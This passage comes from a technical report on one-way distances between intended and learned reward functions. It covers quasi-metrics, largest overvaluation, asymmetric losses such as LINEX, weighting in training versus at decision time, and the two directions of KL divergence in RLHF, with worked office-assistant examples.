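for some finite ρ greater than 1, which is enough for its proofs about learning. W satisfies the same relaxed inequality with ρ = U/L, by the chain above with one extra step. Best-policy regret doesn't satisfy it for any ρ. Moving the 0.9 and both 0.99s closer to 1 makes the two small losses as small as one likes, while the loss from A to C stays at 1.

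### Distance as cost

Mathematicians define quasi-metrics in slightly different ways. In *Hahn-Banach type extension results for linear operators on asymmetric normed spaces*, Cobzaş (2024) requires two points to be the same if the distance between them is zero in both directions.

Lawvere's *Metric Spaces, Generalized Logic, and Closed Categories* (1973) drops that requirement and keeps only two axioms: every point is at distance zero from itself, and the triangle inequality holds. In a commentary written for the 2002 reprint, Lawvere informally describes distance as the "cost or work" of moving one point to another. Zero then means "already achieved" and infinity "unattainably expensive". On this reading, symmetry would be strange to require, since going back may well take more work than going there. The triangle inequality is natural, because the least work needed to get from x to z can't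 exceed the work of going through y. In *lecture 31* of a series on category theory, the mathematician John Baez explains that extra axioms let one prove more theorems, but about fewer things.

Regret measures how much the designers lose when a system pursues R-hat instead of R. The A, B, C example shows that best-policy regret doesn't accumulate along a path the way travel costs do.

Reinforcement learning researchers already use quasi-metrics, but to measure the distance between situations rather than between goals. In a goal-reaching task, each step has a cost until the agent reaches a target situation. In *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023) show that the lowest total cost of getting from one situation to another is always a quasi-metric, and that every quasi-metric is the lowest cost in some environment. Their method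 pushes situations as far apart as possible while keeping each observed step within its known cost, much as two objects joined by several chains can be pulled apart only as far as the shortest chain allows. They tested it on a car that has to get up a hill, where gravity makes the distances very asymmetric. None of the other methods they compared, including a version with a symmetric distance, recovered the true distances accurately both for a single target and for many, as theirs did.

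*Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses quasi-metrics for the same kind of task. According to *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026), estimating such distances over several steps at a time helps with distant targets, but it typically needs stronger assumptions about the environment and can perform worse when the quasi-metric model fits poorly.

In this literature, a "goal" is a situation to reach, and d(s, g) measures how far the agent still has to go, not how far a learned goal is from the intended one. For the agent that ran to the coin's old location, it would measure how far the agent would have to walk from there to the coin. That may be useful to know, but it doesn't measure the value lost, and the idea doesn't apply to goals that have no single destination.

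### The largest overvaluation

The formulas from this work are more useful for comparing goals than the distances themselves. *Learning The Minimum Action Distance* (2025) reviews several quasi-metrics between lists of numbers, and the simplest counts only positive differences, combining the largest one with their average. For two reward functions, the largest positive difference is easy to interpret. It is the largest overvaluation,

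O(R, R-hat) = max over all options x of max(R-hat(x) − R(x), 0).

This is a quasi-metric, and the proof is short. O(R, R) is zero because all the differences are zero. For the triangle inequality, take any third reward function Q. For each option x,

R-hat(x) − R(x) = [Q(x) − R(x)] + [R-hat(x) − Q(x)] ≤ O(R, Q) + O(Q, R-hat).

The right-hand side is at least zero and doesn't depend on x, so it also bounds the maximum over all options. Finally, if O(R, R-hat) and O(R-hat, R) are both zero, neither reward function exceeds the other anywhere, so they are equal.

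Swapping the arguments of O gives the largest undervaluation, which is the maximum over x of max(R(x) − R-hat(x), 0). The office scores well-stocked, overfull and empty weeks at 10, 4 and 1. For the assistant that scores overfull weeks at 12, the largest overvaluation is 8 and the largest undervaluation is 0. For the assistant that scores them at −4, the largest overvaluation is 0 and the largest undervaluation is 8. EPIC gave these two assistants fairly similar distances. O depends only on the difference between the reward functions, so its role asymmetry and its sign asymmetry are the same property.

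O comes from an asymmetric norm, a measure of size p that satisfies p(x + y) ≤ p(x) + p(y) and p(αx) = αp(x) for α ≥ 0, with p(x) = p(−x) = 0 only when x = 0. Unlike an ordinary norm, it may give x and −x different sizes. The distance d(x, y) = p(y − x) is then a quasi-metric. Cobzaş proves that every asymmetric norm is the largest positive value among some possibly infinite list of linear measurements. For example, if an error e is penalized by 3 per unit over and 1 per unit under, the penalty is the larger of 3e and −e. So the largest overvaluation is in a sense the general case, and choosing a different asymmetric norm means choosing which measurements to take the maximum over.

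### The zero-point problem

One problem is that shifting or rescaling scores can change the largest overvaluation without changing the orders. Adding 5 to each of the office's scores creates a largest overvaluation of 5. If the assistant that scores weeks at 10, 12 and 1 subtracts 8 from each, its scores become 2, 4 and −7. It then overvalues nothing, but it still overfills the storeroom and loses the office 6 points a week. Doubling the office's own scores creates an overvaluation of 10.

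The ambiguity is worse over many steps. Gleave and colleagues note that adding a constant c to every reward is a special case of potential shaping, with a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every situation. With γ = 0.9, adding 5 is the same as using a potential of −50 everywhere. Other potentials raise the reward for some steps and lower it for others. So saying that the learned goal overvalues a step means nothing until the two reward functions have a common baseline and scale.

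For one-off choices, Skalse and colleagues mention a simple convention: score some chosen option at zero and scale the remaining scores to a fixed size. But the choice of option matters a great deal. Here are the office (10, 4, 1) and the assistant (10, 12, 1) with two different zero points, each divided by the range between its best and worst scores:

| Option scored at zero | Office | Assistant | Largest overvaluation | Largest undervaluation |
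|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1, 0.33, 0 | 0.82, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Overfull | 0.67, 0, −0.33 | −0.18, 0, −1 | 0 | 0.85 |

The office and the assistant have the same preferences in both rows. When the baseline changes from an empty storeroom to an overfull one, the assistant's main error changes from overvaluing overfull weeks to badly undervaluing all the others, and it no longer overvalues anything. Sign asymmetry therefore requires a meaningful baseline, such as what would happen if the assistant ordered nothing, and the preferences alone don't determine one.

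If the aim is to limit regret, however, scoring each goal's best option at 1 and its worst at 0 works especially well. The assistant picks the option that its learned goal scores at 1. If the intended goal scores that option at 1 − r, the office loses r, and the assistant has overvalued the option by the same amount. So best-policy regret, as a share of the intended goal's range, can never exceed the largest overvaluation. The same argument applies to a series of decisions, with policies in place of options and expected returns in place of scores. Rescaling returns this way also removes the effect of shaping, because shaping shifts the returns of all policies by the same amount.

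The examples already use this scale. For R₁ and R₂, the largest overvaluation is 0.01 in one direction and 0.5 in the other, matching the regret. For A, B and C, it is 0.99 from A to B, 0.01 from B to C and 1 from A to C, so the triangle inequality now holds, with equality. The distance from A to B has risen from 0.1 to 0.99 because it now includes East. On this scale, then, the largest overvaluation is a one-way distance that limits regret in the right direction and still allows comparison through a stand-in.

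One limit of this approach is that finding the best and worst policies for each goal can take as much work as training on it, and reward distances were supposed to avoid that work. The guarantee also covers only systems that reach the best policy by their learned goal. Finally, rescaling gives "overvaluation" a slightly different meaning from its everyday one. For example, an assistant with raw scores of 2, 4 and 1 undervalues well-stocked weeks by 8 and overvalues nothing. After rescaling, its scores are 0.33, 1 and 0, and it overvalues overfull weeks by 0.67.

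### What symmetry was good for

A one-way distance of zero doesn't mean two goals are the same. Suppose, on the 0-to-1 scale, the office scores the three kinds of week at 1, 0.33 and 0, and an assistant has learned 1, 0 and 0. The largest overvaluation is zero, and so is the regret. But if a well-stocked storeroom became impossible, the assistant would be indifferent between an overfull one and an empty one, while the office would still have a preference. Cobzaş notes more generally that a ball of radius zero around a point can contain other points.

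With an asymmetric distance, two learned goals can also both be close to the intended goal but far from each other. With a metric, two goals within ε of the intended one are within 2ε of each other. In the office example, an assistant that has learned the office's goal perfectly and one that has learned 1, 0 and 0 are both at distance zero from it, but the distance from the second assistant's goal to the first's is 0.33. This undermines the clustering of learned rewards, which is one of the better uses for a symmetric distance.

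Convergence also takes two forms. As training improves a learned goal, its overvaluation may shrink to zero while its undervaluation stays the same, or the reverse. The two forms have no standard names. Cobzaş reports that some authors call convergence "backward" when the distance from the limit to the sequence goes to zero, whereas *Local Antisymmetric Connectedness in Quasi-Uniform and Quasi-Modular Spaces* (2026) uses "forward" for the corresponding notion of closeness. *Functional analysis in asymmetric normed spaces* (2010) describes difficulties in relating completeness to compactness. Mathematicians use completeness to show that limits exist and compactness to show that finitely many cases are enough. Kim and colleagues, for example, use compactness to show that a finite set of demonstrators can suffice.

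Taking the larger of the two directions, max(d(x, y), d(y, x)), turns any quasi-metric in Cobzaş's sense into a metric. If d is the largest overvaluation, the result is the largest absolute error. Metelli and colleagues do the same to compare sets of reward functions. Their Hausdorff distance measures how far a true reward can be from the nearest learned one and how far a learned reward can be from the nearest true one, then takes the larger result.

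Taking the larger of the two directions doesn't make best-policy regret a metric, because the result is symmetric but can still break the triangle inequality. For example, three goals could score the four suppliers at (1, 0.9, 0, 0), (0.9, 1, 0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9, 1, 0). The middle goal is at distance 0.1 from each of the others in both directions, but the other two are at distance 1 from each other, more than the 0.2 total through the middle goal.

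Even where the repair works, it removes the distinction that the one-way distance was meant to capture. The assistant that scores overfull weeks at 12 and the one that scores them at −4 both end up at distance 8 from the office's goal. Lawvere advises postponing the repair until the end of a calculation, because the asymmetry "carries considerable information".

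## Asymmetric loss in decision theory

The largest overvaluation counts errors in one direction and ignores errors in the other. Statisticians and economists can treat the two directions differently without ignoring either, by assigning a loss to every error. A loss function L(e) measures how bad an error e is, where e is the estimate minus the true value, so a positive e is an overestimate. The most common choice is squared loss, e², which is the same for an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size.

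Penalizing overestimates and underestimates equally assumes that they do equal harm, which is often false. Samaniego (2010), in *Comparing Bayesian and Frequentist Estimators under Asymmetric Loss*, gives the example of engineers who estimate the peak flow of water for a dam. If their estimate is too high, the dam costs more to build. If it is too low, the water may overflow and threaten lives downstream. Statisticians usually credit this example to the economist Arnold Zellner. Squared loss is convenient because it makes the mean of one's probability distribution the best estimate, but that is no evidence that the two errors are equally harmful.

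### Varian's LINEX loss

In 1975 the economist Hal Varian proposed a loss function that is still the standard asymmetric example:

L(e) = b(exp(ae) − ae − 1), with b > 0 and a ≠ 0.

LINEX is short for "linear-exponential". If a is positive, the loss grows roughly exponentially for overestimates and roughly linearly for underestimates. If a is negative, the reverse is true. b sets the overall scale. When a is close to zero, the formula is approximately ba²e²/2, which is proportional to squared loss.

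| Error | Squared loss | LINEX, a = 0.1, b = 200 | LINEX, a = 1, b = 1 | LINEX, a = −1, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 too high | 16 | 18.4 | 49.6 | 3.0 |
| 2 too high | 4 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| 2 too low | 4 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| 4 too low | 16 | 14.1 | 3.0 | 49.6 |

Varian was writing about real estate, but later accounts disagree about the application. Cain and Janssen (1995), in *Real Estate Price Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, describe it as property tax assessment, while Samaniego describes a seller whose overvalued house stays on the market. Varian's title, *A Bayesian Approach to Real Estate Assessment*, fits the first account better. In either setting, a valuation that is too high can have consequences out of proportion to the error, such as a formal appeal or months without a buyer.

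LINEX may penalize very large underestimates too lightly, since they can also be disastrous. Tsionas describes a version in *Linex and double-linex regression for parameter estimation and forecasting* that has an exponential term for each direction, so the loss rises fast in both directions but at different rates.

### The best guess under LINEX

Suppose the office's ordering assistant has to estimate how many points a bulk deal is worth by the intended goal. Its belief about the true value y is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and variance v, the square of the standard deviation. If it reports x, the error is x − y, and the expected loss is

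b(E[exp(a(x − y))] − a(x − m) − 1).

For a normal belief, the average of exp(−ay) is exp(−am + a²v/2). The expected loss is therefore

b(exp(a(x − m) + a²v/2) − a(x − m) − 1).

To minimize it, set the derivative with respect to x to zero. This gives exp(a(x − m) + a²v/2) = 1, so the exponent must be zero, and

x = m − av/2.

The best estimate is the mean minus a times half the variance. With a mean of 10, a standard deviation of 2 and a = 1, it is 10 − 4/2 = 8. If b = 1, reporting 8 has an expected loss of 2, while reporting the mean has an expected loss of exp(2) − 1, or about 6.4. The estimate of 8 will usually be too low, but it is better to report because it makes large overestimates, which are rare but produce the largest losses, less likely.

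For the dam, a is negative. With a = −1 and the same belief about the water level, the best estimate is 12. So caution can mean aiming high or aiming low, depending on which error does more damage. (Some papers define the error as the true value minus the estimate, which changes the sign in the formula.)

### Piecewise-linear loss

A simpler asymmetric loss charges a fixed price per unit, with one price for overestimates and another for underestimates. The price of 3 per unit over and 1 per unit under that appeared earlier is an example. To find the best estimate, consider raising it by a tiny amount. This costs 3 times that amount if the true value is below the estimate, and saves 1 times that amount if the true value is above it. If F is the probability that the true value is below the estimate, the two effects balance when 3F = 1 − F, so F = 1/4. The best estimate is the 25th percentile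 of the belief. In general it is the quantile

F = (price under)/(price under + price over).

If the loss per unit of error is the same in both directions, the best estimate is the median. As Christoffersen and Diebold (1997) point out in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, one can read the best estimate off the cumulative distribution of any belief, normal or not. For a normal belief, the 25th percentile is 0.674 standard deviations below the mean.

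Cain and Janssen note a difference between the two losses that matters in practice. The LINEX adjustment grows with the variance, but the piecewise-linear adjustment grows only with the standard deviation. For a belief with a mean of 10:

| Standard deviation | Best estimate, LINEX with a = 1 | Best estimate, 3 over and 1 under |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 9.33 |
| 2 | 8 | 8.65 |
| 4 | 2 | 7.30 |

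At a standard deviation of 1, the LINEX loss lowers the best estimate less than the piecewise-linear loss does, and at 4 it lowers it far more. The best estimate therefore depends on how fast the loss grows with the size of the error, as well as on which direction is worse, and people may find that rate hard to state. Cain and Janssen questioned a real estate agent at length about the losses from misjudging a selling price, then fitted several loss functions to the answers. In the piecewise-linear fit, overestimating cost about 1.5 times as much as underestimating. The errors of their price model had a standard deviation of about $8,500. With that spread, the agent's piecewise-linear loss lowers a valuation by about $2,100, while the LINEX loss fitted to the same agent lowers it by about $770.

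A fixed safety margin doesn't solve the problem either. Christoffersen and Diebold show that, for forecasts whose uncertainty changes over time, a margin suited to average uncertainty can be worse than no margin when uncertainty is low. Under LINEX loss with a = b = 1, for example, a margin of 2 is optimal when the variance is 4. If the variance falls to 1, the expected loss with that margin is 1.22, compared with 0.65 for reporting the mean and 0.5 for the best estimate.

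### Rational bias

*Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts* (Zellner, 1986) uses LINEX to argue against the assumption that a good forecast should be right on average. It reports that the ordinary least-squares forecast is inadmissible under LINEX, meaning that some other rule never has a higher expected loss, whatever the truth is, and sometimes has a lower one. The sample mean is the simplest case, and the proof takes a few lines.

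Take n independent, normally distributed measurements of an unknown quantity, each with variance s². Their mean has variance s²/n. If one subtracts a constant c from it, the expected loss is

b(exp(−ac + a²s²/(2n)) + ac − 1).

The expected loss doesn't depend on the unknown quantity, so the same adjustment, c = a·s²/(2n), minimizes it whatever the true value is. The adjusted mean therefore always has a lower expected loss than the plain mean. With a = b = 1 and four measurements that each have a standard deviation of 4, subtracting 2 from the mean lowers the expected loss from 6.4 to 2. With 400 such measurements, the adjustment is only 0.02.

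So a consistent bias is not evidence of bad reasoning. Zellner cites a study of economic forecasters who mostly underestimated inflation and overestimated growth. They may have been irrational, the period may have been unusual, or they may have cared more about errors in one direction. If we assume LINEX loss and otherwise sound forecasts, we can estimate a as −2 times the average error divided by the variance. But Zellner stresses that we can't tell from past errors alone which explanation is right. The same problem arises with a trained system. An assistant that keeps reporting 8 for deals worth 10 on average may have learned to undervalue them, or it may value them correctly and report less to guard against overestimates.

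### The target stays where it is

LINEX loss (for every value of a) and piecewise-linear loss are both zero when the error is zero and positive otherwise. If the assistant knew that the deal was worth 10, it would report 10 under either loss, as the first row of the last table shows. An asymmetric loss changes the best guess only when the target is uncertain, and it leaves the target itself unchanged.

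If designers knew the intended goal exactly and could choose any learned goal, they would choose the intended one, whether the loss was symmetric or asymmetric. So even if doing too much is worse than doing too little, that is no reason to want a learned goal that makes the system do less than intended.

There is one qualification. Designers may know the target but be unable to hit it. Suppose the true value is 10, but the assistant can only report 8 or 12. Squared loss is then indifferent, while LINEX with a = 1 charges 1.1 for 8 and 4.4 for 12. Asymmetry thus also matters for ranking imperfect results, which is what a distance between goals is for. (KL divergence, treated as a loss, has this property too: both directions are zero at a perfect match, but they can rank imperfect matches differently.)

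A loss function also need not be a quasi-metric. Under LINEX with a = b = 1, two overestimates of 2 each give a loss of 4.4, but a single overestimate of 4 gives a loss of 49.6, so the triangle inequality fails. The piecewise-linear loss satisfies it because it comes from an asymmetric norm. Someone comparing a learned goal with the intended one through a proxy therefore has a reason to prefer the piecewise-linear loss to LINEX, even if the true loss is closer to exponential.

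### Weighting in training or at the decision

If errors in one direction are worse, it seems natural to train a system with a loss that reflects this. But there are two places to put the asymmetry. Consider a model that estimates the probability q that a chest X-ray shows pneumonia, and suppose that missing a case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Developers can train the model with an ordinary loss and apply the weights at the decision, flagging an X-ray whenever 99q is at least 1 − q, which means whenever q is at least 1%. Or they can multiply the training loss by 99 for every pneumonia case. The model's best report is then no longer q but

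99q/(99q + 1 − q),

which turns a probability of 1% into a report of 50%. Flagging every report of at least 50% selects the same X-rays as before, provided that the model has learned equally well both ways.

In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models learn equally well. They trained neural networks on chest X-rays and on CIFAR, a standard collection of small labeled photographs, giving one class 99 times the weight of any other. They compared this with training without weights and then adjusting the predictions by the formula above, extended to many classes. They scored both methods on the weighted loss, which weighted training directly minimizes. Lower is better, and each figure is an average over five runs.

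| Class with extra weight | Weighted in training | Weighted afterward | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Infiltration (a hazy area in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% |

On average, weighting after training beat weighted training in every case. For every class except infiltration, even its worst run beat the best run of weighted training. But the asymmetry did have to be included at some stage. In the pneumonia test, models trained without weights and left unadjusted did worse than models trained with weights.

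The paper's explanation is that a classifier must learn how likely each class is, given the image, and then choose a prediction based on those probabilities. The weights give the right incentive for choosing, but they can weaken the incentive for learning. For example, suppose there are only two classes and a model estimates a 50% probability of pneumonia. A closer look at the image would move its estimate to 30% or 70%. This would reduce the expected loss by 12% under the ordinary loss, but by only 6% under the 99-to-1 loss, because the model was already reporting 99% and the new information would change this only to 97.7% or 99.6%. Training adjusts a network in proportion to how much each change lowers the loss, so it does less to develop distinctions that hardly affect the loss.

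This explanation is less certain than the measurements. If pneumonia is rare, the same calculation can give the opposite result. Suppose 1% of patients have it, and further examination would rule it out in half of them and leave the rest with a 2% chance. This reduces the ordinary loss by 12% and the weighted loss by 32%, so weighting strengthens the incentive to learn. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that the incentive is stronger at extreme probabilities, and pneumonia made up only 0.3% of their training images. Their networks chose among many classes, so a two-class calculation is only a rough guide. But earlier work on pneumonia by three of the same researchers used just two classes and found only small effects.

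The practical gains were also smaller than they appear in the table. When final classifications were scored instead of probabilities, weighting afterward raised the pneumonia score from 0.292 to 0.309, but the two methods tied for cardiomegaly and infiltration. Each image had a single label. The paper doesn't cover sequences of decisions or data that change after training, both of which are central to goal misgeneralization.

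### When the order matters

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) looks for general conditions under which it is never worse to learn first and apply the weights at the decision. It models yes-or-no questions. Training produces a spread of probabilities around the overall average, and a wider spread is more informative but harder to achieve. If weighting during training makes a wider spread less valuable to the learner, the learner ends up with a narrower one, assuming the spreads with and without weighting are comparable. Anyone who makes the best use of the probabilities does at least as well with the wider spread, whatever their costs are.

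Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 3 and a miss has a loss of 2, so that acting is worthwhile when the probability of the event is at least 3/5. If ordinary training yields probabilities of 0.1 and 0.7, equally often, then acting only on the 0.7s gives an expected loss of 0.55. If weighted training instead yields 0.3 and 0.5, after correction for the weights, then acting is never worthwhile and the expected loss is 0.8. Changing the threshold afterwards cannot recover the distinction that the model failed to learn.

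Gans shows that the key condition is guaranteed for the standard weighted loss only if neither weight is above 1, the weight in ordinary training. Autor and colleagues scaled their weights so that a model that predicted only the class frequencies would start with the same loss under both methods. With two classes, this scaling always puts the larger weight above 1. So Gans's theorem supports the same advice but doesn't by itself explain the X-ray results.

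Weighting errors in training can also be better when people use the probabilities badly. Gans cites a study of radiologists who often overrode confident and accurate AI assessments with their own worse judgments. A cruder output that already accounts for how bad each kind of error is may help such users more. But as Gans notes, developers could also keep the ordinary training and show users a simple recommendation.

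For learned goals, these results count against training the reward model with an asymmetric loss, even if overvaluation is the worse error. A reward model trained with LINEX might output 8 for the bulk deal. The office then couldn't tell whether the deal is certainly worth 8 or is worth 10 on average but with high uncertainty, and it might want to ask for more information only in the second case. Estimating the mean and the uncertainty separately lets the office distinguish these cases, and the assistant can still lower its estimate to account for uncertainty.

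Many systems have no separate stage at which to do this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a language model to produce outputs that a reward model scores highly, so the preferences become part of the model's behavior. Gans analyzes this case with different mathematics and reaches a more mixed conclusion. If the reward is accurate and the developers' priorities stay fixed, building them in improves the outputs. If the priorities may change, a system that keeps a wide range of possible outputs and picks the best one by the current priorities can do better than a model trained heavily on the old ones. That comparison assumes that finding the best output takes no resources and that the system knows the current priorities when it chooses.

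## The two directions of KL divergence

A policy assigns probabilities to actions, so another way to compare what designers intended with what a system learned is to compare two probability distributions. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions p and q over the same outcomes, it is

KL(p, q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)),

where the sum covers every outcome x and log is the natural logarithm. The divergence is zero if p and q are identical and positive otherwise. It compares behavior, not goals, so it can't distinguish two reward functions that lead to the same policy.

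### Why the order matters

In KL(p, q), the logarithm compares the two probabilities of an outcome, and p(x) sets how much that outcome counts. In KL(q, p), the ratio is inverted and the weights are q(x). Inverting the ratio only changes the sign of each logarithm, so with the same weights, the total would only change sign. The two directions differ in size because they average over different distributions.

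Under logarithmic scoring, a forecaster states a probability for each outcome and loses −log q(x), where q(x) is the stated probability of the outcome that occurs. If the true chance of rain is 50% and the forecast is 90%, the loss is 0.11 when it rains and 2.30 when it doesn't, or 1.20 on average. A forecast of 50% would lose 0.69. The difference of 0.51 is KL(p, q), where p is the truth and q is the forecast. KL divergence is therefore the average extra loss from acting on a wrong belief, much as regret is the value lost by acting on a wrong goal. If the true chance is instead 90% and the forecast is 50%, the extra loss is only 0.37.

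KL divergence therefore has role asymmetry, but it isn't a quasi-metric, because it breaks the triangle inequality. Going from a 50% chance of rain to 25% gives a divergence of 0.14, and going from 25% to 5% gives 0.23. Going directly from 50% to 5% gives 0.83, more than twice the sum.

In this report, forward KL is KL(target, model) and reverse KL is KL(model, target), but usage varies between papers. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) calls the divergence of a trained policy from an earlier reference policy "reverse", which is the more common usage. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) calls the same formula "forward". *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) calls it "forward" in the main text and "reverse" in an appendix. Checking which distribution the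 average is taken over is safer than relying on the name.

### Omitting intended behavior and adding unintended behavior

Suppose the office wants its assistant to split regular orders evenly between two suppliers, North and South, and to place an expensive rush order in 1% of weeks. One assistant learns a policy that is too narrow and almost never uses South. Another learns a policy that is too wide and places rush orders a third of the time.

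| | North | South | Rush order | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Too narrow | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Too wide | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.36 | 0.91 |

By forward KL the too-wide assistant is closer to the intended policy, and by reverse KL the too-narrow one is. For the too-narrow assistant, the forward calculation is

0.495 log(0.495/0.98) + 0.495 log(0.495/0.01) + 0.01 log(0.01/0.01) = −0.34 + 1.93 + 0 = 1.59.

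Nearly all of the forward KL comes from South, which has a weight of 0.495, how often the office wants it. In reverse KL, its weight is only 0.01, how often the assistant uses it. The too-wide assistant's rush orders have a weight of 0.01 in forward KL but a third in reverse KL, where they contribute 1.17.

So forward KL is high when a learner omits intended behavior, and infinite if the learner never does something the office sometimes wants. Reverse KL is high when the learner adds unintended behavior, and infinite if it sometimes does something the office never wants. Researchers call forward KL "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking", where a mode is a peak of the distribution. Neither direction accounts for consequences, so every number in the table would be the same if the third option were a free box of pencils instead of a costly rush order.

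Reverse KL can penalize too little of an action more than too much, which is the opposite of what a cautious designer wants. Suppose an assistant each week either places a rush order or doesn't, and the office wants one in 10% of weeks. Placing one in 5% of weeks gives a reverse KL of 0.017, and placing one in 15% gives 0.012. Forward KL also penalizes the shortfall more, at 0.021 against 0.011. Reverse KL penalizes excess heavily only when it is large, and a rare action has much more room for excess than for shortfall. An action that the office wants in 1% of weeks can be 32 percentage points too common, but at most 1 point too rare.

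Both directions of KL divergence are f-divergences. Wu and colleagues define an f-divergence as the average over q of f(p(x)/q(x)), where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. If p is the learner and q the target, f(t) = t log t gives reverse KL and f(t) = −log t gives forward KL. Replacing f(t) with t·f(1/t) swaps the roles of the two distributions, so a divergence is symmetric if this replacement leaves it unchanged. Total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities, is symmetric. It still ranks the two assistants, putting the too-narrow one 0.49 from the intended policy and the too-wide one 0.32 from it, so symmetry doesn't make a measure neutral between omissions and additions.

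### Where each direction appears in training

Language models first learn by imitation, in pre-training. As Zeng and colleagues describe it, developers minimize the average of −log π(x) over a large collection of texts, where π(x) is the probability that the model gives to text x. This average is the logarithmic score, with the distribution of the texts treated as the true one. It differs from KL(texts, model) only by an amount that training can't change, so imitation minimizes forward KL. This direction is convenient because developers have samples of the text they want the model to imitate, but no formula for how probable each text is. However, a model that can't match the texts exactly will tend to spread its probability too widely.

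Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes later and uses the other direction. Developers train a reward model on people's comparisons of outputs, then train the language model to maximize

J(π) = E[R-hat(x)] − β KL(π, π-ref).

Here R-hat is the learned reward, the average runs over the model's own outputs, and π-ref is the reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. This penalty is a reverse KL with π-ref as the target, so it is high when the trained model often produces outputs that the reference policy would rarely produce.

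### What KL-penalized training aims at

A few lines of algebra give the policy that maximizes this objective. Writing the penalty out in full gives

J(π) = Σ π(x) [R-hat(x) − β log(π(x)/π-ref(x))].

Since R-hat(x) equals β log exp(R-hat(x)/β), the two terms combine into one:

J(π) = −β Σ π(x) log(π(x) / (π-ref(x) exp(R-hat(x)/β))).

The expression under π(x) isn't yet a probability distribution, because it doesn't add up to 1. Let Z be its sum over all outputs, and define

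π*(x) = π-ref(x) exp(R-hat(x)/β) / Z.

The objective then becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, π*).

Training can't change Z, so the best policy is π* itself, which has zero divergence from π*. Its probability for each output is the reference policy's probability times an exponential of the reward, normalized. If the learned reward overvalues an output, the exponential amplifies that error. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference policy as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it.

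The objective thus contains two reverse KL divergences, one from the reference policy π-ref and one from π*. Neither policy is the intended goal, so KL from the reference policy measures how far training has moved the model, not how far the model is from the intended goal. Suppose the too-wide assistant is the reference policy, and the learned reward is 1 for either regular order and 0 for a rush order. With β = 1, the solution places rush orders in 16% of weeks. With β = 0.256, it matches the intended policy exactly. With β = 0.1, rush orders almost disappear. The exact match has a divergence of 0.36 from the reference policy, while an assistant that learned nothing has a divergence of zero.

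It is also hard to tell from β alone how far training will move the policy from the reference. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) calculates the β needed to reach a target accuracy when a checker marks each output right or wrong. For a target of 90% correct outputs, β should be about 0.23 if the reference policy is right 10% of the time and 0.45 if it is right half the time. If the reference policy is already right 90% of the time, β should be infinite.

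### Evidence on which direction works better

Two studies from 2026 compared the directions while keeping the rest of the method the same, and reverse KL gave better final results in both. He et al. trained Qwen2-7B to give helpful answers, using one penalty for moving away from the original model and another for moving away from the current version in a single update. They changed the direction of only the second. Over three runs, forward KL gave steadier progress but a lower final reward, and they concluded that it made the model too conservative to discover better answers. A larger model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, provided the reward in both training and this evaluation, so the result shows that reverse KL was better for pursuing the learned goal. That does not necessarily bring a system closer to the intended goal.

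In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the direction of the KL penalty toward the reference policy. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems and measured how often at least one of 16 attempts was correct.

| Benchmark | Problems | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 500 | 75.6% | 84.8% |
| AIME24 | 30 | 22.3% | 32.2% |
| AIME25 | 30 | 18.9% | 11.8% |
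| AMC23 | 40 | 70.6% | 79.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 674 | 53.1% | 58.6% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 46.4% | 48.0% |

Reverse KL scored higher on five of the six, and Yao and colleagues suggest that forward KL keeps the model's outputs more varied than is useful for mathematics. Getting correct answers is close to what the designers want, so these results are better evidence than a reward model's score. But they depend on how one estimates the penalty. Yao and colleagues also used the average divergence in each batch of outputs to calculate a baseline, which they subtracted from the estimate. With that change, reverse KL fell to 68.3% on MATH500, while forward KL scored 75.2%.

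By contrast, the earlier *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found that forward KL clearly outperformed reverse KL when the target was a rough stand-in derived from the current policy. It explains that reverse KL forced the model to imitate a flawed target, whereas forward KL only stopped the model from discarding options that were plausible under the target. This fits the office example, where a penalty on additions also discourages good ones if the target is too narrow.

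### Loss of diversity

After reinforcement learning, language models often give more accurate but less varied answers. Several researchers blame reverse KL for the loss of variety. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that training with reverse KL produced a single style of solution, while forward KL produced several. The paper compares forward KL to continually rehearsing old knowledge.

The formula for π* complicates this explanation. If two outputs have the same reward, the exponential multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same as in the reference policy. A model that reached π* would therefore lose no variety among equally rewarded outputs.

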